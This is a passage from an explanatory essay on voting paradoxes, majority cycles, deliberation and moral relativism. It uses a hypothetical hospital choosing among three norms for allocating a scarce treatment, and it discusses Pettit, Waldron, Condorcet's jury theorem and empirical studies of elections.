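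The extreme version of Ostrogorski's paradox, in which the winner is unpopular on every issue, seems to be rare. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, it cannot happen with two issues, and in models of large electorates its probability stays below 2% with three issues and is nearly zero with four. These figures don't measure how often a winning code is unpopular on most issues, which would still be a problem. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least 75% of the vote across the issues, because it requires more than half the people to lose on more than half the issues, which puts more than a quarter of all the votes on the losing side.

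Whole codes do have an advantage when the issues are logically connected, because their authors can make each code consistent before anyone votes. The ninety people could choose among the three complete positions on assisted dying that they hold. But each position has thirty supporters, so there would still be no majority.

### Does a group need consistent reasons?

A hospital has to know whether its doctors may assist, but it could leave the reasons to each person's conscience. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) argue that outcomes often matter more than agreement on reasons. They imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane thinks the rib restaurant has better food but wants the bistro because it is nearby. Lisa wants the rib restaurant for its food. Two of the three think quality should decide, and two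 think the ribs are better, so a vote on reasons would send them to the rib restaurant, which would be bizarre when two of them want the bistro.

Kornhauser and Sager accept that moral judgments, unlike tastes, are subject to standards outside the person who makes them, but they deny that this always gives reasons priority over conclusions. In their abortion example, a third of a community wants to keep existing restrictions, a third wants to ease them for the sake of gender equality, and a third wants to ease them for the sake of autonomy. Two thirds reject each argument for easing the restrictions, yet two thirds think the restrictions are unjust. The people in that second majority may be surer of their conclusion than of any principle behind it. Someone can likewise be certain that doctors must not end lives and only fairly confident of D, and a vote on principles would ignore that difference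 in confidence.

Pettit replies that a group with a lasting purpose can't avoid the dilemma by keeping quiet about its reasons, because its past decisions constrain what it can consistently decide later. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority could vote yes even if every member's own views are consistent, and the party would then be ridiculed for its inconsistency. It must either let its earlier decisions settle some later ones or openly revise the earlier ones, and it can't keep revising them if it wants people to take it seriously.

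This argument is strongest when the decisions can't all be carried out, as with the party, which can't keep its promises without borrowing. But suppose the ninety people never vote on a principle. In January they allow competent patients to stop eating and drinking in order to die, which they all think depends on P. In March they allow surgeons to perform purely cosmetic operations on request, which they think depends on D. In June they forbid assisted dying. Each decision has sixty supporters, and a hospital can follow all three.

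The patient whom the hospital turns away in June can still ask why, and any reason the group gives will conflict with one of its earlier decisions. Pettit argues that a group's power over people is arbitrary unless they can challenge its reasons. Members could each explain their own vote, as judges sometimes do, but members leave while the group continues, and a large group has too many to question one by one. Pettit concedes that for a group as large as an electorate, we may only be able to ask that each person's views be consistent.

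Kornhauser and Sager object that a legislature would struggle to stay consistent over time. If it passes one law because a claim is true and another because the same claim is false, it isn't clear whether the later law cancels the earlier one. They add that Pettit can't ignore this problem, because a legislature that voted on its reasons afresh each time could justify its laws with contradictory reasons, and those reasons wouldn't help anyone who wanted to challenge the laws.

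Even if Pettit is right that such groups need consistency, it doesn't follow that they should vote on principles. They could keep the conclusion and revise a principle instead, and a case Pettit discusses suggests they sometimes should. In it, a defendant deserves a retrial if the court used inadmissible evidence or relied on a forced confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and a third finds neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two judges think the defendant deserves a retrial. Pettit agrees that refusing a retrial would be implausible. He suggests that the judges could revise a vote on one of the grounds, treat "either fault occurred" as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if they all reject it. These options are sensible, but they let the judges' view of the outcome affect how they handle the reasons, which is close to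 what Kornhauser and Sager wanted.

The ninety people could similarly rewrite D to say that doctors may carry out whatever a patient may rightly choose, except ending the patient's life. This exception changes nothing for those who accept D but reject P, since they already think patients may not choose death. Those who accept only P could support the revised D if ending life was their only objection to the original. P, the revised D and the ban on assistance are consistent, and each would then have sixty supporters, but only the thirty people who originally accepted P alone would agree with all three.

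## How often majority cycles occur and whether discussion prevents them

Profile B, in which majorities prefer L to E, E to N and N to L, is invented. If real opinions almost never produce such cycles, a group has little reason to worry about them.

### The chance of a cycle

The simplest estimate assumes that each person is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, independently of the others, which social choice theorists call an impartial culture. Three people ranking three options can produce 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings. Twelve of these produce a majority cycle, so the chance of one is 5.6%. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives the figures for very large groups.

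| Options | Chance that no option beats all the others |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 49% |

The chance of a cycle among three options is below 25% because the three two-way votes are linked. A person who ranks A above B has a two in three chance of also ranking A above C, so an option that wins one vote tends to win others. If the votes were independent, their eight possible results would be equally likely, and the chance would be 25% because two of the eight are cycles.

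Real opinions aren't random, which usually makes cycles less likely. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that for three options and a very large group, random rankings make cycles most likely, unless majorities in the wider population already form a cycle. If a whole country were divided like profile B, for example, asking more people would make a cycle more likely.

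The result doesn't rule out cycles in small groups either. Suppose slightly more than half of a population ranks the options A, B, C, and the rest divide equally between B, C, A and C, A, B. The population has no cycle, because A beats both of the others. But A's lead over C is tiny, so nearly half of all randomly chosen committees of 101 people could have a cycle.

### What elections show

In elections, cycles are much rarer than the random model predicts. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and found only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner. That cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.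 Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five had a cycle, whereas random rankings would have produced about 700.

Actual ballots give similar results. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the winners of American ranked-choice elections were almost always Condorcet winners, so almost all of these elections had a Condorcet winner.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. People gave lower ratings to parties further from them on a left-right scale, and they seldom ranked the party in the middle last. This pattern can prevent cycles even if some rankings don't fit the scale. For three of the parties in the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings. In most elections the ratings also reflected two or three underlying dimensions. McKelvey's theorem about cycles in such spaces considers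 every possible position, whereas an election offers only a handful.

Condorcet winners can be less common in rankings of other things. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wide range of ranking data, including Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France. Overall, 86% of its "elections" had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of the city rankings did. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city tied at least one two-way vote and lost none. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city.

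### Riker's examples and Mackie's reply

Riker thought that cycles were almost universal but usually hidden, because we rarely know people's full rankings. He therefore spent much of his career on detailed case studies, as *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) describes. Two of his examples were attempts to attach a racial question to a bill in the US Congress. The Wilmot Proviso of 1846 would have banned slavery in land taken from Mexico, and the Powell amendment of 1956 would have denied federal school-building money to segregated schools.

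In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) re-examined every serious example of a cycle and concluded that cycles are not frequent or harmful enough to matter for democracy. He found no cycle behind the Powell or Wilmot votes. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie, 2009), he adds that politicians in both cases told their audiences that they were voting strategically, so observers could tell what they really wanted.

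Hinich (2005), reviewing *Democracy Defended*, called Mackie's reading of the research "excessively argumentative". Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, surveyed the evidence and judged the question unsettled. Cycles have also probably occurred in some large electorates. Polls before Romania's 2009 presidential election suggest that Basescu would have beaten Geoana, Geoana would have beaten Antonescu, and Antonescu would have beaten Basescu. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports an estimated probability above 99% that the election had at least one cycle.

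Barbaro and Kurella's later, larger data set supports Mackie's claim that cycles are rare in mass elections. Legislatures are harder to judge, because a roll call records only a few yes-or-no votes and both sides have to infer the rest of each member's ranking.

The same data give less support to Mackie's other claim, that the common voting rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of elections. In the Netherlands in 2010, the Condorcet winner was a party with 7% of the vote. So even when a cycle is unlikely, the choice of voting rule can decide who wins.

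### From parties to norms

None of these studies had people rank whole moral norms, and there seems to be very little direct evidence about how often such rankings cycle. Even the worldwide experiment on pay did not collect second choices.

Cycles may be more common among norms than among parties, because parties compete along a left-right scale that most voters know, while L, N and E have no familiar order. Many groups that choose between norms, such as hospital ethics committees, are also small, and *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) points out that research on cycles has mostly concerned large elections. But moral opinions are surely not random. I guess that cycles among norms are less common than the random model implies and more common than in national elections, but that is a wide range.

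### Agreeing on what the question is about

If a shared scale prevents cycles in elections, perhaps people who lack one can create it by talking. John Dryzek and Christian List defended this idea in 2003. Discussion rarely makes everyone want the same thing, but it might lead people to agree on the dimension along which the options differ, which List calls meta-agreement.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) breaks the process into three steps, using energy policy as an example.

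1. People settle on a common issue, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They place the options in the same order on it. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and dearer, and wind is cleaner and dearer still.
3. Each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side.

Meta-agreement could break the cycle in profile B, where 40 people rank the norms L, E, N, another 35 rank them N, L, E, and another 25 rank them E, N, L. Suppose all hundred people agree that the real issue is how much medical information should affect who gets the dose. E uses none, N uses each patient's present condition, and L adds a forecast of how long each patient would live. N lies between E and L on this scale, so L's supporters should prefer it to E. If they change their ranking to L, N, E, then N beats L by 60 to 40 and E by 75 to 25. This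 removes the cycle, even though nobody has changed their first choice and no norm has a majority. Only sixteen of L's forty supporters would need to change their ranking for this to happen.

### Deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls. Organisers of these polls interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question competing experts and then answer the original questions again.

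The polls covered thirteen issues. In six Texas polls, people ranked ways of meeting electricity needs, and three of these polls also covered broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other polls concerned Australia's head of state, changes to the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns.

The researchers measured how close the rankings were to being single-peaked as S = m/n, where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number of them whose rankings fit one line. Profile B scores 0.75, because the remaining rankings fit one line when E's 25 supporters are left out. If nobody is indifferent between options, S can't fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four or 2/15 with five.

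| Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention beforehand (electricity policies, revenue sharing) | 0.486 | 0.627 |
| Moderate attention (electricity goals) | 0.308 | 0.424 |
| High attention (airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy) | 0.751 | 0.745 |

Across all thirteen issues, S rose by an average of 0.101. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was for revenue sharing in New Haven, an issue whose options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half of the New Haven participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, S for revenue sharing rose mainly during the period that included the revenue-sharing discussion, so that discussion probably caused most of the rise.

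On the issues with data on knowledge, S rose by an average of 0.147 among the half of participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the other half. This suggests that people did more than copy the rankings of politicians they liked. On the three issues with high public attention, S rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest.

These results support the claim that discussion can give rankings more structure, but they don't show that it prevents cycles, because every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, even where S was below 0.25. The results are least encouraging for the issues that most resemble moral norms. When Texans ranked five goals for their electricity supply, only about a third of their rankings fitted the best available line after a weekend of discussion.

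### When discussion creates a cycle

Discussion can also make majority cycles more likely. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) ran computer simulations of people who change their rankings during discussion while giving some weight to their own opinions. The simulated people could be indifferent between options, and single-peakedness no longer guarantees a consistent majority ranking when indifference is allowed. Single-plateaued rankings, in which neighbouring options on the line can tie for first place, do guarantee one.

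Discussion generally moved the simulated groups towards this pattern. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles instead of removing them. Both results held whether or not the group reached meta-agreement.

A much cruder case than the simulations shows how this can happen. Suppose L's supporters first rank the norms L, N, E, so that N beats both of the other norms. After listening to E's supporters, who rank them E, N, L, they concede that drawing lots (E) is better than treating the sickest first (N), but they still put L first. Their ranking becomes L, E, N, and the group now has profile B, which contains a cycle. If E's supporters had persuaded them completely, E would have had 65 first choices.

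People tend to hold moral convictions firmly, so the simulations are a reason for caution about assuming that discussion prevents cycles over moral norms. The simulations don't contradict the Deliberative Polls, where moderators and balanced materials may have made people more willing to reconsider.

### Sharing a scale without sharing its meaning

People can agree on the issue but still disagree about how the options are ordered on it. Suppose all hundred people accept that the question is how much medical information should count. E's supporters put N in the middle because L requires a forecast. The supporters of L and N put L in the middle because they think a clerk can estimate years of life from age and diagnosis, while judging urgency takes a doctor at the bedside. Each person's ranking in profile B is then single-peaked on that person's own ordering of the options, but the majority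 cycle remains.

There may also be more than one reasonable scale. In each row below, the group starts from profile B, and one camp changes its second choice to fit the scale.

| What the group thinks the issue is | Order | Who changes | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much medical information should count | E, N, L | L's supporters | N |
| Whether to favour the sickest or those with most to gain | N, E, L | N's supporters | E |
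| How much it should matter that a patient is about to die | N, L, E | E's supporters | L |

(E lies in the middle of the second scale because a lottery favours neither kind of patient. L lies in the middle of the third because it counts an imminent death only through the years lost.)

Any of the three norms can therefore win, depending on how the group describes its disagreement. Whoever writes the briefing materials could have as much influence as a chair who sets the order of votes. L's supporters may also have had a good moral reason for ranking N last, and agreeing on a scale doesn't refute it.

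The scale that best fitted the rankings changed during eight of the thirteen discussions that List and colleagues studied. In Australia, a directly elected president was at first both the middle option and the Condorcet winner. After the discussion, a president appointed by parliament was both. The new scale didn't decide the result, though, because by then 64% of those with a clear first choice put that option first.

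### What discussion can do about conflicting norms

Some people who seem to hold different norms may find they really disagree about a fact or a threshold, and those disputes are easier to settle. A group can also drop any norm that everyone ranks below some other norm. If its members then agree on a scale and where each norm belongs on it, a majority vote will have a consistent result.

Discussion does not reliably produce a majority for one norm. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue in 21 Deliberative Polls, and found no strong or routine tendency for opinions to converge. List and colleagues report that, before discussion, eight of thirteen issues had an option that more than half of the people with a clear first choice put first. Afterwards six did, and no issue had gained a majority that it lacked before.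 In one of the Texas polls, the leading electricity policy fell from 72% of first choices to 35%, even though S rose from 0.374 to 0.496.

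## What majority support shows about what is right

Suppose discussion did produce a majority, and sixty of the hundred people came to accept L. Choosing a rule would be easier, but they wouldn't necessarily have learned anything about ethics. Majority support might make L right, be evidence that L is right, or make it fair for the hospital to follow L whether or not L is right. The lack of a majority raises a different problem for each of these possibilities.

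### Can a majority make a norm right?

Cultural relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a culture. The simplest form of the view is that an act is right in a society if and only if the society's prevailing norm permits it. *Cultural Relativism* (Tilley 2000), a critique of such views, distinguishes agent relativism, in which the relevant norms are those of the actor's culture, from appraiser relativism, in which they are those of the culture of the person judging the act.

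Both versions need a prevailing norm, and among the hundred people the result depends on what "prevailing" means.

| What has to prevail | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|
| A norm that more than half accept | No norm prevails, so no option is right or wrong |
| A norm that a sizeable group accepts | L, N and E all prevail, so treating Ben is both required and wrong |
| A verdict on a single option that more than half accept | All four options are wrong |
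| The norm with the most supporters | L prevails, so treating Ana is right |

The usual objection to relativism, shown in the first two rows, is that it leaves a divided society with either no moral truth on the matter or contradictory moral truths. Letting majorities settle each verdict separately can still produce a contradiction. In the assisted dying case, majorities accepted both principles but rejected the conclusion that follows from them. If majority support made moral claims true, both principles would be true and that conclusion would be false.

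The last row at least gives a consistent answer, but it makes rightness depend on things that seem irrelevant to it. If six of L's supporters switched to N, treating Ana would become wrong, although nothing about Ana had changed. If L's forty supporters split equally over how large a gain must be to count, and each version of L were treated as a separate norm, N's thirty-five supporters would be the largest group. The sixty people who reject L would also be mistaken by definition until more people agreed with them.

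Relativists don't have to define what is right by majority opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the view as making moral truth or justification relative to a group's "traditions, convictions, or practices". Switzerland, for example, has an official practice for allocating donor organs, whatever individual Swiss people think of it. But if that practice is what makes an allocation right, it is hard to see what the stakeholders were arguing about when officials consulted them on what the practice should be.

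### Relativism without a majority

A more promising reply is that the relevant groups are smaller than the whole society. Treating Ben is then right for N's supporters and wrong for L's, without contradiction. The philosopher David Velleman defends a similar relativism in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, but he applies it to communities rather than camps within one. On his view, an act is wrong only for members of some community, just as a person is tall only relative to some population.

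This works best when communities live apart. The hospital has only one dose, and dividing the hundred into three groups doesn't settle what it should do. Under agent relativism, the right choice would depend on which doctor was on duty. Under appraiser relativism, it would depend on who was judging the doctor. People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a doctor's profession accepts L and her church accepts N. It seems reasonable to assume, as Tilley does, that a moral judgment is valid for a group only if it is valid for each member. The contradiction then arises again for this doctor, who is both required to treat Ben and forbidden to.

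It is also unclear whether the camps still disagree. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* gives the example of Alice, who judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, and Barbara, who judges that it wasn't. The two judgments look incompatible, and people argue as if they were. But if Alice only means "wrong by my group's norms" and Barbara means "not wrong by mine", both could be right, and they would have nothing to argue about. Velleman gives a partial answer. A member of a community who says that a practice "is wrong" is guiding action, while an outsider who says it is "wrong for them" is only describing the community, even if both state the same fact. This explains why moral claims feel different from sociological ones, but it doesn't give L's and N's supporters a common question to disagree about.

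The relativist Gilbert Harman bases morality on agreement instead of popularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that telling someone they ought to do something implies that they have a motivating reason to do it, and that people usually have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, he also defends the possibility that different people are subject to different ultimate moral demands.

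For the hundred, this means looking for what they have all tacitly accepted. They may have an understanding that the hospital won't sell the dose to the highest bidder, but none about L, N and E. There would then be a moral truth about selling the dose, but none about L, N and E. That is more believable than "no moral truth at all", and it doesn't depend on whether any camp has fifty-one members. However, someone who never joined the agreement, even tacitly, would have no obligation under it. Many philosophers think a moral demand can apply to people who don't care about it, so they reject the link to motivation.

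If subgroups cause trouble, a relativist can make moral truth relative to individuals instead, a position usually called subjectivism. Jesse Prinz holds something like this. On his account, the truth of "X is right" depends on whether the speaker has a sentiment of approval towards X. Each of the hundred now has a moral truth, but what the majority thinks no longer matters. It is also difficult to be wrong on this view. If one of N's supporters approves of treating Ben only because she has misread his chart, it would be strange for her approval to make it true that the hospital should treat him.

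A relativist could respond to that problem by appealing to what people would accept after reflecting and correcting their mistakes. According to *Moral Relativism and Moral Realism*, Harman would count one such theory as a form of relativism. On this theory, "it would be wrong to do X" means that the speaker would feel obliged not to do X if normal, impartial and fully informed. This allows people to be mistaken about what is right, but it is unclear whether fully informed people would still disagree. If all hundred would accept the same norm, the theory gives everyone the same answer and is hard to distinguish from the objectivism it was supposed to replace. If they would still split three ways, the original problem remains. The Deliberative Polls found no strong tendency for opinions to converge, but their participants had only a weekend of discussion and were far from fully informed.

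David Wong accepts this possibility, within limits, in his version of relativism. He holds that more than one morality can be true, but that human nature and the purposes of morality, such as making cooperation possible, rule many out. L, N and E could all pass this test, but they would pass because of what they do for the people who live by them, so their shares of support would again be irrelevant. Relativism can therefore be consistent with norm pluralism, but only if it gives up the idea that majority support makes a norm right.

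### Can a majority be evidence?

Votes can be evidence of a fact without making it true. The classic argument for trusting them is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and each person independently has the same probability p, greater than one half, of choosing the correct one. Then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (taking odd sizes to avoid ties) and approaches 1. That probability is the sum of C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where n is the number of people, k is the number who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

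This argument can still hold with three norms, even though a person may then be less than 50% likely to pick the correct one. List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that each person only has to be more likely to vote for the correct option than for any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely than any other to get the most votes, and the probability that it does approaches certainty as the group grows.

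In one case they calculate, each person has a 0.40 chance of choosing the correct norm and chances of 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing the other two. These probabilities happen to match the shares of L, N and E.

| Number of people | Two options (0.60 and 0.40) | Three options (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75.3% | 41.0% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 60.5% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 69.2% |
| 301 | nearly 100% | 83.4% |
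| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 96.5% |

Each percentage is the probability that the correct option gets more votes than any other. The last figure is high because random variation matters less in large groups. With 1,000 people, the correct norm should get about 400 votes and its nearest rival about 350. The standard deviation of that 50-vote lead is only about 27 votes, so the lead rarely disappears.

In this model, the correct norm almost never gets a majority. Its expected share is 40% however many people vote. Votes can therefore be excellent evidence of which norm is correct even when no norm has a majority, and anyone who ignores a vote because no option passed 50% discards useful information.

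However, the calculation assumes that people are more likely to choose the correct norm than any other, which a vote can't establish. Goodin and David Estlund point out that if 60% of a large electorate supports one of two propositions, the theorem implies that voters are on average right either 60% or 40% of the time, and we still have to decide which. Similarly, we would expect a 40/35/25 split if L is correct and people have a 40% chance of being right, but also if E is correct and they have a 25% chance. If people are more drawn to a particular mistake than to the truth, a larger group is more likely to make that mistake.

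We can check how reliable people are on some questions. Weather forecasters have track records, and a doctor's diagnoses can turn out wrong. Moral judgment has no comparable record, since we would already have to know the moral truth to score the answers. People have probably been reliable on some moral questions, such as whether to torture children for fun, but large numbers of people once accepted slavery. Neither fact is much evidence of how good people are at choosing between L and N.

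The theorem also requires the correct norm to be on the list. If Persad and colleagues are right that no single principle is enough, all hundred people have chosen a wrong norm, and asking more people to choose from the same list would not help.

### Shared upbringing and shared mistakes

People rarely form moral views independently. They learn them from parents, schools and religions, and they hear the same arguments. A secret ballot doesn't make their votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, two votes can be correlated even if neither influences the other, because something else influenced both.

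A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before anyone votes, L, N and E are equally likely to be correct, and that each person has a 0.40 chance of choosing the correct norm and a 0.30 chance of choosing each of the others. If the hundred people judge independently, the 40/35/25 split makes L about 80% likely to be correct. (L's lead of five votes over N favours L by a factor of (0.4/0.3)⁵, or about 4.2, and its lead of fifteen over E by a factor of about 75.)

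Now suppose that the hundred people belong to twenty families of five and that everyone copies their family's grandmother. The published result would still be 40, 35 and 25, but there are only twenty separate judgments, eight for L, seven for N and five for E. L's probability falls to about 46%, not much above the 33% it started with.

One response is to treat votes as independent once we take shared influences into account. Among people with the same upbringing, for example, one person's vote may carry no further information about another's. But then people with that upbringing must be likely to be right, and some upbringings are misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because taking more shared influences into account makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that people are always likely to be right.

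A weaker version of the theorem for two options avoids the tension by assuming only that the shared influences help more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better, but they no longer approach certainty. If a society's traditions lead people towards the truth in seven cases out of ten and away from it in the other three, the majority in a very large group will be right about 70% of the time, and adding voters will not improve on that. This version seems to describe moral opinion much better than Condorcet's original theorem. It also suggests that agreement between societies with separate traditions is stronger evidence of what is right than the same number of votes within one society.

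Discussion also makes votes less independent, because people hear the same arguments. But it gives them evidence and objections they hadn't considered, which usually makes each person more likely to be right. Discussion therefore improves the group's judgment unless the arguments are bad, in which case more people make the same mistake.

Full rankings provide some evidence beyond first choices. List and Goodin compared several voting rules for fifty-one people, each with a 0.40 chance of choosing the correct option and a 0.30 chance of choosing each of two others. Plurality picked the correct option with a probability of 0.666, and the Borda count, which uses full rankings, with a probability of 0.760. They consider such differences small, and the differences shrink in larger groups. To get these figures, they had to assume that an option popular as a first choice is also popular as a second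 choice. In profile A, however, L has the most first choices, and all sixty other people rank it last. That pattern would be very unlikely if everyone were leaning towards L because it is correct, so the full rankings weaken the apparent evidence for L from first choices.

### Evidence of what?

All jury theorems assume a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. But if a norm is right because this group's majority supports it, as in the first idea about majorities, the majority is right by definition, and its votes aren't evidence of anything further. Anyone who appeals to the wisdom of crowds in ethics therefore has to reject that first idea.

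Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, but the theorems don't require a correct answer of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that constructivists, who think people in some sense make moral facts, can also use the theorems, provided those facts are made before the vote. For instance, if the right norm for a hospital is the one its society has already settled on, a committee's votes could be evidence of which norm that is. But if each camp's judgments are true relative to its own standards, the three camps are answering different questions, and adding up their answers makes little sense.

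### Can a majority make it fair to act?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues for majority decision without making any claim about who is right. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) is mainly about whether courts should be able to overrule elected legislatures on questions of rights. Waldron assumes a reasonably democratic society whose members take rights seriously and disagree about them in good faith. They still need a common rule, and the procedure for choosing it can't assume that one side is correct, because they disagree about which side is.

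Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost a vote and asks why she should put up with the result. Supporters can try to convince her that the decision was right, but she may reasonably still disagree. They can then tell her that the vote gave her view as much weight as it could while giving everyone else's view the same weight. Waldron argues that a court can't tell her this, because a few judges made the decision and she had no equal part in it.

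The allocation case has no majority to follow, so this argument supports only a weaker conclusion there. Waldron recommends majority decision "or something like it". Plurality, a runoff and the Borda count all treat the hundred people equally, but each picks a different norm in profile A. May's theorem singles out majority rule only when there are two options. Equal respect rules out letting the hospital director impose E because the director likes it, but it doesn't determine whether to adopt L, N or E, or which fair voting method to use.

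In a footnote, Waldron accepts a limit on voting that Ronald Dworkin persuaded him of. If an overcrowded lifeboat must lose a passenger, it would be wrong to vote on whom to throw overboard, but a vote between general rules, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest, would be fair. By this standard, the hundred may vote on L, N and E but not on Ana, Ben and Cleo. But generality isn't quite enough. Everybody on the lifeboat can see who is oldest, so a vote to send the oldest is a vote against a particular person. The hundred would do better to choose their rule before they know who the patients are.

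Others doubt the step from equal respect to majority voting. Charles Beitz thought this step relied on too narrow an understanding of equal respect, which may also place demands on what a group decides. If a majority voted to give the dose only to people of its own religion, the losers could fairly complain of disrespect even though everyone's vote had counted equally. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, argues that Waldron is wrong to infer from disagreement alone that a democratic government must be neutral.

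### People who always lose

The best-known objection to majority rule concerns minorities who lose again and again. Waldron replies by distinguishing the decisional minority, the group that loses the vote, from the topical minority, the group whose rights are at stake. Losing a vote is not in itself oppression, since the losers may have been wrong about what rights people have. Oppression becomes a danger when the two minorities are the same people.

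Suppose E's twenty-five supporters are a mixture of healthy and sick people who happen to like lotteries. They may be disappointed when the hospital adopts L, but L treats them no worse than anyone else. If instead they all have a condition that shortens life, L will usually put them behind other patients and benefit the people who outvoted them, so having had an equal vote does little to answer their complaint.

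Waldron agrees that his argument fails for what American lawyers call discrete and insular minorities, especially those that face prejudice and share too few interests with others to form alliances. But he doesn't think this means courts should decide, because judges may share the prejudice. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) replies that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto laws that may violate fundamental rights.

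Waldron denies that every group that keeps losing deserves special protection. His example is Bolsheviks in the United States. He seems right about protection from injustice. But he defends majority decision because it gives each person the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. Members of a religious minority that has lost every vote on moral questions for fifty years may have been treated justly each time and still doubt that they have had much of a say.

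Norm pluralism can make this problem better or worse. When no camp has a majority, each needs allies, so a camp that loses one decision may be on the winning side of the next. But if the group always adopts the norm with the most supporters, L's forty people could win every time and the other sixty would always lose.

### From no majority to no answer

People sometimes conclude that there is no right answer because we can't agree on what is right. This follows only if a norm must be accepted by most people to be correct, and of the theories discussed so far, only the majority version of relativism includes that premise. A hundred people could guess the population of Chad without any guess getting a majority, and there would still be a correct answer.

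Anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in, have a better argument from disagreement. People have long disagreed about the basic questions of ethics, including many who are well informed and careful. Perhaps the best explanation is that there is no fact for them to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most arguments for relativism start from deep disagreement and add that reasoning could not plausibly resolve all of it.

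This argument depends on how well informed the disagreement is and whether it would last, and we can't learn either by counting supporters. If 90% of well-informed people accepted L and 10% could never be argued out of N, an anti-realist could still appeal to the disagreement. But if the hundred were divided 40/35/25 only because most of them had misunderstood the medical facts, the division would be no evidence against moral truth.

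Realists can answer that moral questions are hard and that self-interest distorts people's judgment of them. Waldron, whose case rests on lasting disagreement, insists that such disagreement is compatible with a truth about rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that critics accuse relativists of exaggerating moral diversity, because superficial differences often hide underlying agreement. L and N do share a concern for patients' lives.

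If realism is true and exactly one of the three norms is correct, at least sixty of the hundred people are mistaken. Anyone among the hundred who has no special reason to think they judge better than the others should probably be less confident in their own norm, though they can still be sure that there is a correct answer.

Anti-realists disagree about what the gap amounts to. An error theorist thinks all moral judgments are false, so even unanimous support for L wouldn't have made it right, and the lack of a majority changes nothing. An expressivist thinks moral judgments express attitudes such as approval and don't describe facts, so the hundred have conflicting attitudes and no fact is missing. An expressivist doesn't have to call all three norms equally good, because that would be another moral attitude, one that none of the hundred holds. An expressivist who supports N can still call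 L wrong and argue against it.

Realists also don't have to believe that every moral question has exactly one answer. A realist might think that L and N are both acceptable ways to allocate a scarce treatment and that E is not. The hospital would then do nothing wrong by choosing L or N, even if all hundred people supported E, because L and N would be acceptable on their merits.

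## Ways to decide when no norm has a majority

Somebody has to decide who gets the dose, whatever the truth about L, N and E. The hundred people could use any of seven procedures, all of which have serious defenders. Several of the best defences come from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, where one person is unsure which moral theory is true. Someone who is 40% confident in L, 35% in N and 25% in E faces a problem that looks much like the group's.

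### Following the largest group

Under plurality rule, the group follows the norm with the most supporters. That norm is L, so the group treats Ana or Cleo. Voting theorists mostly dislike plurality rule, but *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) proves that when each person can vote for only one option, it is the only rule that meets May's four conditions, restated for any number of options.

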